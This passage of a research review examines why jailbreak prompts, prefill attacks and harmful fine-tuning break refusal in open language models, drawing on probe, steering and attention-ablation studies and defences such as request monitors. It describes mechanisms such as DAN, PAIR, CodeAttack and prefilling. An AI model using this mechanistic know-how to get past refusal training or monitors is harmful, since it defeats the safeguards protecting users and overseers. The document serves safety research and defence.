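Ball and colleagues also asked whether jailbreaks work by making requests look less harmful to the model. They computed a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, then measured how similar the activations at the end of the instruction were to it. Successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

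However, the size of the drop didn't predict how well a jailbreak worked. Prompts that hid the request among other writing tasks lowered the reading most, but they weren't the most successful. The poetry version succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen 14B, a role-play prompt casting the model as an evil confidant lowered the reading less but succeeded on 97% of requests. Ball and colleagues conclude that hiding harm may not be the only way to jailbreak a model.

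Zhao and colleagues, who read harm and refusal at different tokens, scored each request for harm at its last token:

Δ_harmful = average over layers of [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

where h is the activation and each μ is the average activation for one kind of request. A positive value means that the request looks more like a typical harmful request than a harmless one. They computed a similar score for refusal at the last token of the template.

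Zhao and colleagues measured both scores on three kinds of prompt-level attack, which were optimised suffixes, persuasive rewording, and templates that wrap the request in a jailbreak prompt. Suffixes and templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harm score stayed high for some of these prompts. Persuasion sometimes made the harm score negative as well. They also built a detector that flags a request when Δ_harmful is positive. The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts that the detector flagged.

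| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The harm signal almost always persisted under adversarial suffixes but often failed under persuasion, especially in Llama-2. In Qwen2, however, templates hid the signal more than persuasion did.

Persuasion may lower the harm reading because it replaces the harmful instruction with text that gives an acceptable-sounding reason, whereas a suffix leaves the instruction in place. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, flagged none of the persuasion prompts that worked on Llama-2 and only 17.8% of those that worked on Qwen2. Since a different model also failed to flag most of these prompts, the low readings may reflect the wording more than any special effect on the target model's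 safety training.

*HARC*, which uses its measurements to design a training method, plotted three attacks by their harm and refusal readings at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the two directions are far apart. DAN, a role-play attack, lowered refusal and left harm recognition in place. PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request until the target complies, lowered the harm reading and left refusal active. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, lowered both, so its readings were much like those of harmless prompts. *HARC* reports similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B.

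According to *HARC*'s summary, successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but the paper's PAIR prompts succeeded with that direction active. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, found something similar in Llama-2-7B. They converted the activations at each layer into the words that the model would be most likely to produce from them. For an example PAIR prompt, words of refusal remained likely from the middle layers to the last one, and no words of agreement appeared. They conclude that such prompts fail to deceive the model at the first token of the reply. The two studies used different models and methods, so the result probably isn't a measurement error, but neither study explains why the models complied anyway.

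*HARC* also measured harm and refusal over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The readings for DAN and PAIR moved close to those for ordinary harmful replies, while CodeAttack's stayed lower on both axes. *HARC* interprets this to mean that the model recognises the harm too late to change course. But a successful jailbreak produces harmful text, so a high reading during the reply may show only that the model has processed what it just wrote.

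*HARC* left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. That analysis covered one suffix on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, so the evidence on suffixes is thin. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that suffixes would fall near DAN on *HARC*'s map of attacks, with low refusal and high harm.

### Whether detectors transfer between attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested for a common mechanism by training probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They ran 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 attack methods, on five open models. If successful jailbreaks share a feature, a probe trained on some attack methods should also work on methods it wasn't trained on.

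The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models, and at least 70% for the other two, on attack methods included in the training data. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method averaged under 70% for most models and often fell below random guessing. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

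Probes may also transfer poorly because they have learned to recognise attack methods. These methods differ greatly in how often they succeed, so a probe could score well by identifying the method and learning its usual success rate. Ball and colleagues found that activations cluster by jailbreak type, even for optimised suffixes that differ from one request to the next. A probe that relied on recognising methods would fail on a new one even if every jailbreak worked in the same way, so low accuracy on unseen attacks is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks.

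Probes transferred better on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning, than on the other four models. A model with little safety training may comply for the same reason whatever the attack, while an attack on a well-defended model may have to exploit a specific weakness. But attacks also had a median success rate of 26% on Ministral, compared with 2% to 10% on the others, so its probes probably had more successful examples to learn from.

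Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' activations. Pushing them towards predicted success nearly doubled the attack success rate, and non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. This shows that the probes found features that affect compliance. But they tested the intervention on harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the result doesn't show that each attack works through those features.

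He and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, rather than to predict jailbreak success, and then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreak prompts as safe. In Llama-2-7B, they classified attacks that hid the request in nested fiction or code as safe in every layer. They classified prompts from PAIR and from AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts by repeated selection, as harmful in the later layers.

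The early-layer result deserves less weight than the later one because the probes approached 99% accuracy on ordinary requests only from about layer 10. A prompt that looks safe before then may be one the model hasn't processed enough to classify. The differences in later layers are better evidence that jailbreaks vary in how well they hide harm.

### Why the readings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where each study measured activations. The table compares the four studies that aimed to measure whether the model still detects harm.

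| Study | Token | Layers | Harm reading under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Template token after the request | One middle layer | Falls for most attacks, least in MPT 7B |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the request | Average of all layers | Persuasion often lowers it and suffixes rarely do |
| *HARC* | Last token of the request | Layer 27 | PAIR and CodeAttack lower it and DAN does not |
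| He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Every layer | Nested fiction and code lower it and PAIR does not in late layers |

Ball and colleagues and He and colleagues both read the activations after the template had begun, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly represented refusal. The "harmfulness" readings from the first two groups may therefore track whether the model is about to refuse. When He and colleagues converted the directions of two of their probes into words, the safe side gave words such as "Sure" and the harmful side gave "cannot" and "Sorry", which is consistent with this.

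For PAIR, *HARC* found a low harm reading and a high refusal reading, while He and colleagues found a high harm reading. These findings are consistent if He and colleagues' probes mostly detect refusal.

Ball and colleagues saw the problem and repeated their analysis with a harmfulness vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens. Jailbreaks still lowered the reading, but by less in every model except MPT 7B, so part of the original drop probably came from refusal.

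Refusal also depends on the template tokens that follow the request. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 100.0% to 85.3%. Activations measured at the last token of the request can't reflect the effect of these tokens, because they come later. The best position for measuring can also vary between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, measured similarity to the refusal direction at the last prompt token for Qwen3-8B and at the fifth from last for Llama-3.1-8B.

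In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found that the harm and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12, so a measurement there can't separate them well. Yin and colleagues took their refusal direction from layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. The signal that survived jailbreaks in the middle layers of their models may therefore be partly a harm signal, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm recognition survives many attacks.

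The same attack can affect models differently. Jailbreak templates left harm recognition intact in both Llama models but hid it about half the time in Qwen2-7B. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to study harmful requests reworded to look harmless. The rewording worked 70% of the time in both models tested, but the features for harm behaved differently in the two. The main measurements in all these studies come from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how larger models respond.

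Researchers use "refusal direction" for different vectors. Arditi and colleagues compute theirs by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, while Zhao and colleagues contrast refused requests with accepted ones. These groups mostly overlap in ordinary use, but they differ on requests that a model wrongly refuses or accepts, which include all successful jailbreaks.

A single harmfulness direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed one for each category of harm, and the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. The same comparison gave 0.89 for refusal directions. An attack could therefore hide one kind of harm better than another, and an average over many categories would not show this.

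### Different routes around the same safety training

The attacks could work in different ways and still defeat the same safeguard. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training makes a small change to a model's weights that acts mainly on unsafe inputs. Jailbreak prompts produce activations that avoid the effect of this change, so the model processes the prompts much as it would safe ones.

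A little algebra shows why several attacks could have this effect. Suppose that safety training changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. For an activation x, the new output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

For a safe request, ΔWx is close to zero and the output barely changes, while for a plain harmful request, ΔWx is large enough to lead to a refusal. A jailbreak works if it changes x so that ΔWx is small again. Suppose, as a simplification, that ΔW responds only to one feature of x. A suffix could shrink that feature by drawing attention away from the request, and persuasion could shrink it by rewording the request to look less harmful. Both attacks would then make ΔWx small, but through different processes.

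Harmful fine-tuning could instead shrink or reverse ΔW, much as it lowered g in the toy example. In that case, restoring x would not bring refusal back.

PAIR is the hardest case for this account. If PAIR prompts leave the refusal signal active, as both *HARC* and He et al. found, at least some of what safety training added is still responding to them. The model complies for some other reason, which might arise after the point where the studies measured activations or in directions they didn't measure.

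### What a similarity score leaves open

Most of these studies measure the cosine similarity between an activation and a direction. A drop in similarity doesn't always mean that the signal itself shrank. The cosine similarity between an activation x and a direction r of length 1 is

cos(x, r) = (x · r) / |x|

so it also falls when x gets longer for unrelated reasons. Suppose that a harmful request gives x · r = 4 and |x| = 10, for a similarity of 0.4. If an attack adds a large component perpendicular to r and doubles the length of x, the similarity falls to 0.2 even though the projection is still 4. Such a drop can still matter, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, so the relative size of a signal affects what later layers receive. But an attack that drowns out the refusal signal differs from one that prevents it from forming, and cosine similarity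 alone can't separate them. The head measurements of Arditi and colleagues help here, because they show that the main sources of the signal wrote less of it.

The harm measurements of Ball and colleagues also compare successful jailbreaks with plain harmful requests, so a low reading may only reflect that the model was about to comply. A better test would compare successful and failed attempts that use the same attack method. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* did this for reworded requests. When the model still refused, the refusal features were about as active as for the original request. This suggests that rewording succeeds in those models only when it changes the refusal signal, but the evidence is correlational.

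To show that an attack works by lowering a signal, an experimenter would have to restore the signal to its level without the attack, change nothing else, and check whether the model refuses. Ball and colleagues came closest, but their vectors included every difference between the attacked and unattacked prompts, and they didn't scale the vectors to how far each attack had lowered the refusal signal. This restoration experiment would be especially useful on PAIR prompts. The refusal signal is already active on those prompts, so restoring it should change little, and if the model still complied, lowering the signal couldn't be how PAIR works.

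## Causal experiments on prefilled replies

Prefilling suits this kind of restoration experiment because it leaves the request unchanged. The attacker's words come after the request, so the model's architecture prevents them from changing how the model processes it, as persuasive rewording can. In July 2026, Kwon ran experiments, mainly on the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, to investigate how strongly the model registered the harm in requests that it went on to answer, and why this didn't lead to a refusal.

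### Harm readings on requests the model answers

Starting the model's reply with a short agreeable phrase lowered its refusal rate on 100 AdvBench requests from 1.00 to 0.03. Kwon trained a probe on activations at the last token of the prompt to separate AdvBench requests from harmless instructions, with scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (AdvBench). The average score was 0.975 for AdvBench requests the model complied with, 0.966 for those it refused and 0.055 for harmless instructions. In the four main models, which have 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the average score for requests the model complied with was between 0.91 and 0.98.

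The closeness of 0.975 and 0.966 is weaker evidence than it looks. The model refused almost no requests under attack, so the refused group consists of harmful requests given without the prefill. The two groups probably contain mostly the same requests, and prefilling can't change any request's score.

A weaker prefill gave a more informative comparison, because the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. The harm score predicted whether it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer, while request length and the number of alarming words did no better than chance. So the harm signal still influenced the outcome when the prefill was weak enough that the model sometimes refused. Kwon describes the full-strength prefill as overpowering this signal. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence.

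The probe may also measure whether the model is about to refuse, rather than harm. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the position it reads mostly reflect this, and the model refused nearly all the harmful training requests. One result suggests that the probe does track harm. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests written to sound dangerous, the model refused 59% of the harmless requests, but their average harm score was only about 0.23. The distinction matters less for prefilling, because either signal at that position would survive the attack.

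The dataset is a bigger problem. The probe averaged 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on the harmful requests in XSTest, which are worded differently. Adding a second harmful dataset to its training raised the scores on harmful requests, but also raised false alarms from 12% to 64% on the harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Any-Depth Alignment* used a broader set of conversations, including adversarial ones, and found that harmful and harmless cases overlapped in Llama-3.1-8B's activations just after the prompt. Prefilling doesn't change the model's internal representation of a request, but that representation may only weakly indicate harm when the request is less blunt than those in AdvBench.

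### Restoring refusal during the reply

Kwon first replaced the whole residual vector at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful prompts, and the model refused every time. An average taken from harmless prompts had the same effect. Apparently, overwriting the vector disrupts the continuation regardless of the new content, and this model then refuses by default. The refusals are therefore not evidence that the harmful-prompt average repaired the model's safety behavior.

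Adding only the harm direction at the tokens of the reply restored 48% of refusals. For comparison, 24 random directions of the same length, perpendicular to the harm direction and added one at a time, restored 14% on average. Their individual results ranged from 0% to 60%, so part of the effect comes from pushing the activations in any direction. When Kwon computed the harm direction from 200 requests and tested it on 100 others, the direction restored 42% of refusals, compared with 13% for random directions.

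The effect also depends on which tokens the direction is added to. Adding it only to the reply's tokens made the model refuse 12% of harmless requests. Adding it to every token, including the request's, restored 58% of refusals on harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones, probably because it made those requests look harmful.

Next, Kwon varied which part of the reply received the direction:

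| Where the harm direction was added | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Whole reply | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First generated position only | 9% |

The "reply" here is a window of 22 tokens, 4 prefilled and 18 generated by the model. The first half is therefore about 11 tokens, which fits the account of shallow safety training, although correcting a single token was not enough. Adding the direction only to the generated tokens restored at most 3%, so the attacker's prefilled tokens had to be corrected as well.

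The most effective repair used the model's own refusing state. Kwon averaged the activations at one middle layer over the early generated tokens, once for replies without a prefill (s_plain) and once for replies under attack (s_attack), and took the difference:

d = s_plain − s_attack

Adding d to the first half of the reply brought the refusal rate back to 74% on 100 requests not used to compute d. A random vector of the same length restored no refusals. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the same procedure gave a rate of 69%, compared with 2% for a random vector.

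The averages in s_plain come from replies in which the model was already writing a refusal, so d may partly reflect refusal wording as well as any judgement about the request. But if d simply forced refusals, the model would also have refused far more harmless requests, and its refusal rate on those rose only from 12% to 18%. Something about the harmful requests must therefore have contributed to the refusals.

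A repair along one direction can fail even when refusal is recoverable. Kwon used the weaker prefill to compute a direction separating refused from answered requests. Adding that direction under the full attack restored almost no refusals. A probe using all activation dimensions predicted refusal with an AUROC of about 0.85, while no single direction exceeded 0.73, so the decision seems to be spread across several directions in this model. A failed single-direction repair in a fine-tuned model would therefore not by itself show that fine-tuning had destroyed the ability to refuse.

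*Any-Depth Alignment* restored refusal without editing activations, by re-inserting the marker that starts the assistant's turn after the prefilled text and letting the model continue from there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of prefilled harmful text. With the marker re-inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The model could still refuse, but it rarely did when it continued the attacker's text without the marker.

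### Cutting attention to the attacker's words

To find out why the prefilled words have so much influence, Kwon stopped the model from attending to them while it wrote its next few tokens. An attention head gives token j the weight

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

where s is a raw score. Adding ln(1 − λ) to sⱼ multiplies exp(sⱼ) by 1 − λ, so λ = 1 removes the token entirely and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Kwon did this to the prefilled words in every head and layer for the first nine steps of generation. The prefilled words normally received only about 8% of the attention. As a control, other runs removed the same amount of attention from tokens elsewhere in the prompt.

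The cut raised refusal from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% for the control. Making the cut later in the reply had almost no effect. The return of refusals has two possible explanations. The prefilled words might have been suppressing a safety mechanism that recovered once the model stopped reading them. Or they might have been guiding how the text continued, as any opening does, and this model might refuse when the text loses continuity.

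A base model can help separate these explanations because it has no safety training to suppress. Kwon therefore ran the same cut on the base versions of Qwen2.5. Base models don't normally refuse, so Kwon measured the share of replies with harmful content, shown in the table.

| Model | Prefill, no cut | Attention to prefilled words cut | Same amount cut elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
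| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models depended on the prefilled words about as much as the small chat model did. This suggests that prefilling works mainly through the tendency to continue a text, which a model learns before any safety training. Kwon calls this passive conditioning, as opposed to active suppression of a safety feature.

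The control shows that ordinary continuation is enough to produce this dependence, but it can't rule out an additional safety-specific effect in the chat model. Kwon looked for one by tracking where the probability went when the cut made compliant words less likely. In the chat model, about 24% of the lost probability moved to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training therefore adds a small tendency to refuse, though the measurement can't show whether the prefill had been suppressing that tendency.

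Most of the compliance also remained after the cut. The cut can't affect the first generated word, which the model computes from the last prefilled token, and that word and later ones can still carry information from the prefill. In the 7B chat model, refusals didn't return (20%, against 24% with no cut), even though the harmful content disappeared. All four models relied on the prefilled words, but whether refusals returned depended on the model.

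Prefilling thus seems to work without damaging the refusal process. Harmful fine-tuning may still depend on the same tendency to continue a compliant opening, because once a fine-tuned model has written one, it processes those words much as it would process an attacker's.

### Attention heads that continue and attention heads that refuse

In March 2026, Deng and colleagues studied an attack that is in effect a prefill, because the phrase they moved ends up where the model's reply begins. They ranked attention heads by how much each seemed to contribute to the jailbreak, then switched off the ten highest-ranked and measured the attack success rate. They called heads safety heads if removing them made the attack more successful, and continuation heads if removing them made it less successful.

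The ranking is hard to interpret because, as the paper describes the calculation, a head with no influence would get the highest score. The later tests are better evidence because they include random heads for comparison. Switching off three safety heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat raised the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 34.0%, and switching off three continuation heads lowered it to 11.2%. Switching off three randomly chosen heads gave 15.6%.

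Deng and colleagues then used both groups in a defence. At each step they computed the model's raw next-token scores three times, once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified, and combined them:

z = z_normal + α(z_safety − z_continuation)

where α sets the strength. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, this reduced the attack success rate from 26% to 11% in Llama-2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same formula with random heads reduced it only to 24% and 30%.

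The safety heads that resist continuation in Llama-2 also seem to support its recognition of harm, while in Qwen2.5 they seem mainly to drive refusal. Deng and colleagues asked each model whether a request was harmful, using a variant of the question Zhao and colleagues had used to separate harm from refusal. Removing the safety heads in Llama-2 cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, removing them left the share at 97.1%, but amplifying them lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the model had started refusing instead of answering the question.

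Both studies explain the attack as a contest between continuing the text and refusing, and both show that a modest intervention can change the outcome. Kwon also tested base models, whereas the head study had no model without safety training. On its own, the head study therefore can't show whether the continuation heads existed before safety training or acquired their role during it.

The two studies disagree about how concentrated refusal is. Kwon switched off each of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 336 attention heads in turn, and refusal never fell. The disagreement may be partly because Kwon used plain harmful requests, which the model refuses by a wide margin, whereas Deng and colleagues tested heads under attack, when a small change could alter the outcome. Kwon also didn't test individual neurons. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports single neurons that control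 refusal in Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models, so refusal may be concentrated in parts of the network that the head tests didn't cover.

### A monitor that reads the request

Prefilling can't alter the activations over the request, so it can't affect a monitor that uses only those activations. Kwon's probe, used this way, flagged every harmful AdvBench request under attack and raised no false alarms on ordinary instructions. Its accuracy would have been the same without the attack. The XSTest scores show that its accuracy falls on requests unlike the training data.

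Kwon doesn't claim the placement as new, because a prefill can't affect existing classifiers that screen users' requests either, for the same reason. The protection covers only attacks on the reply, since suffixes and rewording change what the monitor reads, and fine-tuning can change how the model computes it. Someone running an open model on their own hardware can also remove such a check, as *Any-Depth Alignment* points out about its own defence.

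### How far the results can be trusted

Kwon is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, but the paper lists every control and its outcome. About a third of the checks weakened or overturned the result they tested. One such result was a sharp drop in the harm reading at the start of a prefilled reply, which looked like the attack displacing the refusal decision. A harmless opening about a fun fact lowered the reading even further, so the reading depended on the words at that position. This is a reason to distrust any harm measurement taken inside a reply without a similar control.

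The full set of experiments covers only Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. The basic pattern of a high harm score and a much lower refusal rate also appeared in a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model, where prefilling cut refusal from 1.00 to 0.15. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable to prefilling, with larger models generally no more robust than smaller ones. This shows that prefilling also works on larger models, but it does not establish the mechanism.

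Kwon counted refusals by searching for set phrases. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* rejects this method because a model can open with an apology and then give harmful content, or decline without using a standard phrase. Kwon partly answers this objection. In a sample of 50 attacked replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and a manual reading found 45 of those harmful. An automatic score for harmful content also fell whenever refusals rose. But the main causal experiments generated only 18 tokens per reply, too few to show whether a restored refusal would have continued.

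### The same tests on fine-tuned models

Researchers could run most of these experiments on a fine-tuned model, but the guarantee about the request would no longer hold, because new weights can change how the model processes it. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning rotated the models' harmfulness-related directions by an average of 54.4°, a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original directions. A probe trained on the original model could therefore give wrong results on the fine-tuned one even if the information about harm were still there.

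*Any-Depth Alignment* comes closest to repeating the harm measurement. After fine-tuning on harmful replies, a probe on the re-inserted markers still flagged about 90% of prefilled harmful replies in Gemma-2-9B and nearly all of them in Llama-2. The probe could have been detecting harm in the reply rather than the request, so this result doesn't show that the model still represented the request as harmful. A test on the request alone would also need a base model for comparison, since Reblitz-Richardson found that representations of moral content can form before safety training.

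*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) ran a similar state transplant on a model fine-tuned on harmless data. It found that the signal for refusal still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher, which resembles the competition between refusal and compliance in prefilled replies. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model at the first reply token restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the final layer's output almost directly determines the next word. A transplant at a middle layer, with random vectors and harmless requests as controls, would match Kwon's more closely. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) also patches activations between checkpoints, so the method is available.

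The attention cut can't be applied directly to a fine-tuned model, because no part of its reply was written by an attacker. An experimenter could instead cut attention to the model's own first few compliant words. If harmful content then fell as it did under prefilling, the fine-tuned model would be relying on the same tendency to continue from a compliant opening. If it didn't, the new weights would probably be producing compliance at each token without help from the opening. Kwon suggests a related test, repeating the cut on matched models with shallower and deeper safety training, but did not run it. No one appears to have published either experiment.

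## Probing and repairing models attacked through their weights

A weight-level attack could break refusal at any stage, from reading the request to writing the reply. Researchers measure the same model before and after an attack to locate the damage, and some then try to repair the attacked copy. The damage differs between weight-level attacks, so there is no single fine-tuning mechanism to compare with jailbreak prompts.

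### Two fine-tuning attacks on one model

In 2024, Leong and colleagues compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained one copy on harmful requests with compliant answers, and trained the other to adopt a new, obedient identity and introduce itself at the start of each reply. They analyzed versions of the two models with similar harmfulness scores, about 4.5 out of 5, so any internal difference is unlikely to be due only to one attack working better.

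To test the first stage, recognising harm, they built a probe at every layer of the original model. Each probe uses a direction d, the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, taken at the last token of the prompt. It scores a new activation x by σ(d·x), which rises as x moves further in the harmful direction. They applied these probes to both attacked models, using a test set that mixed harmless instructions with harmful ones they had written and 100 from JailbreakBench.

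In the original model, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests well from about layer 14 to the end of the network. Their accuracy across layers was almost the same in the identity-trained model. In the model trained on harmful examples, the probes also worked from layer 14, but their accuracy fell sharply after layer 19. Leong and colleagues conclude that training on harmful examples disrupts the harm signal in the upper layers and that identity training does not.

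They also measured how far each attack had moved the activations. Training on harmful examples moved them much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and identity training moved both by about the same distance. From this they infer that the identity shift is perpendicular to the harm direction. Equal distances don't establish that. If an attack adds the same vector s to every activation, the gap between the two groups stays the same whichever way s points:

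(mean(harmful) + s) − (mean(harmless) + s) = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A uniform shift along d could therefore push every request below the level that triggers refusal and still leave harmful requests ranked above harmless ones. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would not detect this shift. F1, an accuracy score that depends on a fixed cut-off, should. Leong and colleagues used both measures. The inference is probably right, but the probe results support it better than the distances do.

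The second stage is the opening of the reply. Leong and colleagues collected the most common first tokens and compared their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, before and after each attack. The logit of "Sorry" fell by 10.3 after training on harmful examples and by 5.1 after identity training. Because probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit, harmful examples made "Sorry" about 30,000 times less likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change, and identity training made it about 160 times less likely. Both attacks raised the logits of compliant openings by about the same amount on average.

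Leong and colleagues traced these changes with the logit lens, which converts the output of a single attention or MLP block into word scores. In both models, the final MLP contributed most to the change, mainly by raising the scores of compliant words, and attention after layer 23 contributed in the same direction. Training on harmful examples was the only attack that also made the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 contribute less to the scores of refusal words. The probes start to fail in about the same layers, so they infer that this attack blocks the refusal signal by suppressing these MLPs. The overlap is suggestive, but they didn't restore those MLPs in the attacked model to see whether refusal came back.

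For the third stage, completing a refusal, they started the attacked models' replies with the opening of a refusal written by the original model and had a safety classifier judge the rest. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, the attacked models still gave unsafe replies about half as often as they did without one. The identity-trained model did worse than the other, and Llama-2's default safety instructions helped only a little.

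A model with no safety training does much better than that. In Qi and colleagues' results, the base version of Llama-2 has a ratio of only 0.03 when its response opens with "I apologize, but I cannot". The two studies used different instructions and judges, but the gap is large. Fine-tuning on harmful data seems to undo safety training and also weaken the model's ordinary tendency to continue a refusal once it has started, which shallow safety training relies on.

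*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found the same failure in a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, after training it on harmful code. It sorted 110 HarmBench requests by the attacked model's probability of opening with a refusal. Of the 32 requests where this probability was at least 0.9, 22 received a reply that began as a refusal and then turned harmful. Of the 68 requests between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 did. A test that checks only the first token, or searches for refusal phrases, would badly overstate such a model's safety.

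### Lost information or a moved direction

When Leong and colleagues' probes fail in the upper layers, the information about harm may have disappeared, or the attacked model may now represent it along a different direction. Distinguishing these possibilities requires training a new probe on the attacked model.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* fine-tuned three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful examples and fitted such probes separately to each model before and after the attack, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. After the attack, the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests from HarmBench. The probes fitted after the attack still had an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, and their curves nearly overlapped with the original models' curves.

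The two results are compatible if fine-tuning rotates the direction that carries the harm signal. If it rotated the direction by 60°, for example, a probe fitted before fine-tuning would pick up only half of the gap between harmful and harmless requests. The rest of the signal would still be present in a direction that the probe doesn't measure. Leong and colleagues' result may therefore reflect a moved signal more than a lost one, although nobody has fitted new probes to their models.

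A newly trained probe has the opposite weakness, since it can use any difference between the two sets of requests, including topic and wording. Even a base model that had never learned to refuse might pass the same test. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* therefore claims only that the information remains decodable, and leaves open whether the original safety mechanism survives.

Zhao and colleagues tested harm recognition at the last token of the request, before the template tokens where the refusal signal forms. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful examples, the models accepted unseen harmful requests, but the harm score Δ_harmful hardly changed, regardless of the number of examples. They report a similar result for the refusal representation, which is more surprising because in an unattacked model that representation tracks whether the model is about to refuse. A model that complies while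 its refusal signal stays high matches the fine-tuned row of the toy example, where p stays at 4 and later layers respond to it less.

Zhao and colleagues' training data may explain why the model's internal signals changed so little. They got the compliant answers from the model itself, by pushing its activations away from refusal and recording what it wrote. Once a reply had started, the model probably already gave such answers a high probability. Lyu and colleagues' analysis of training implies that a model learns little from words it already predicts confidently. Leong and colleagues used another model's answers, which leave more to learn. If this explanation is right, harmful fine-tuning damages a model's internal signals more when the training answers are less familiar to it, and "supervised fine-tuning" covers attacks that do different amounts of damage.

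### Three weight-level attacks at equal harmfulness

Kabir and Tiganj compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and abliteration on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first two used requests from the same small pool of harmful requests. All three attacks brought both models close to the maximum harmfulness score of 5. The attacked Qwen models scored between 4.59 and 4.98 on two test sets where the original scored 1.04 and 1.60.

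The study has two versions, which differ on one important result. The benchmark scores in the table come from the earlier version, *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*. GSM8K tests school maths, HumanEval tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

| Benchmark | Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Abliteration | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
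| GSM8K | Qwen | 71.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 9.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 84.6 | 81.5 | 84.2 | 0.7 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 34.8 |
| HumanEval | Llama | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| IFEval | Qwen | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| IFEval | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning severely degraded both models' abilities, while the other two attacks left most abilities intact. However, reinforcement learning lowered Llama's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 64.1 to 49.1 and its score on TruthfulQA from 55.0 to 45.0.

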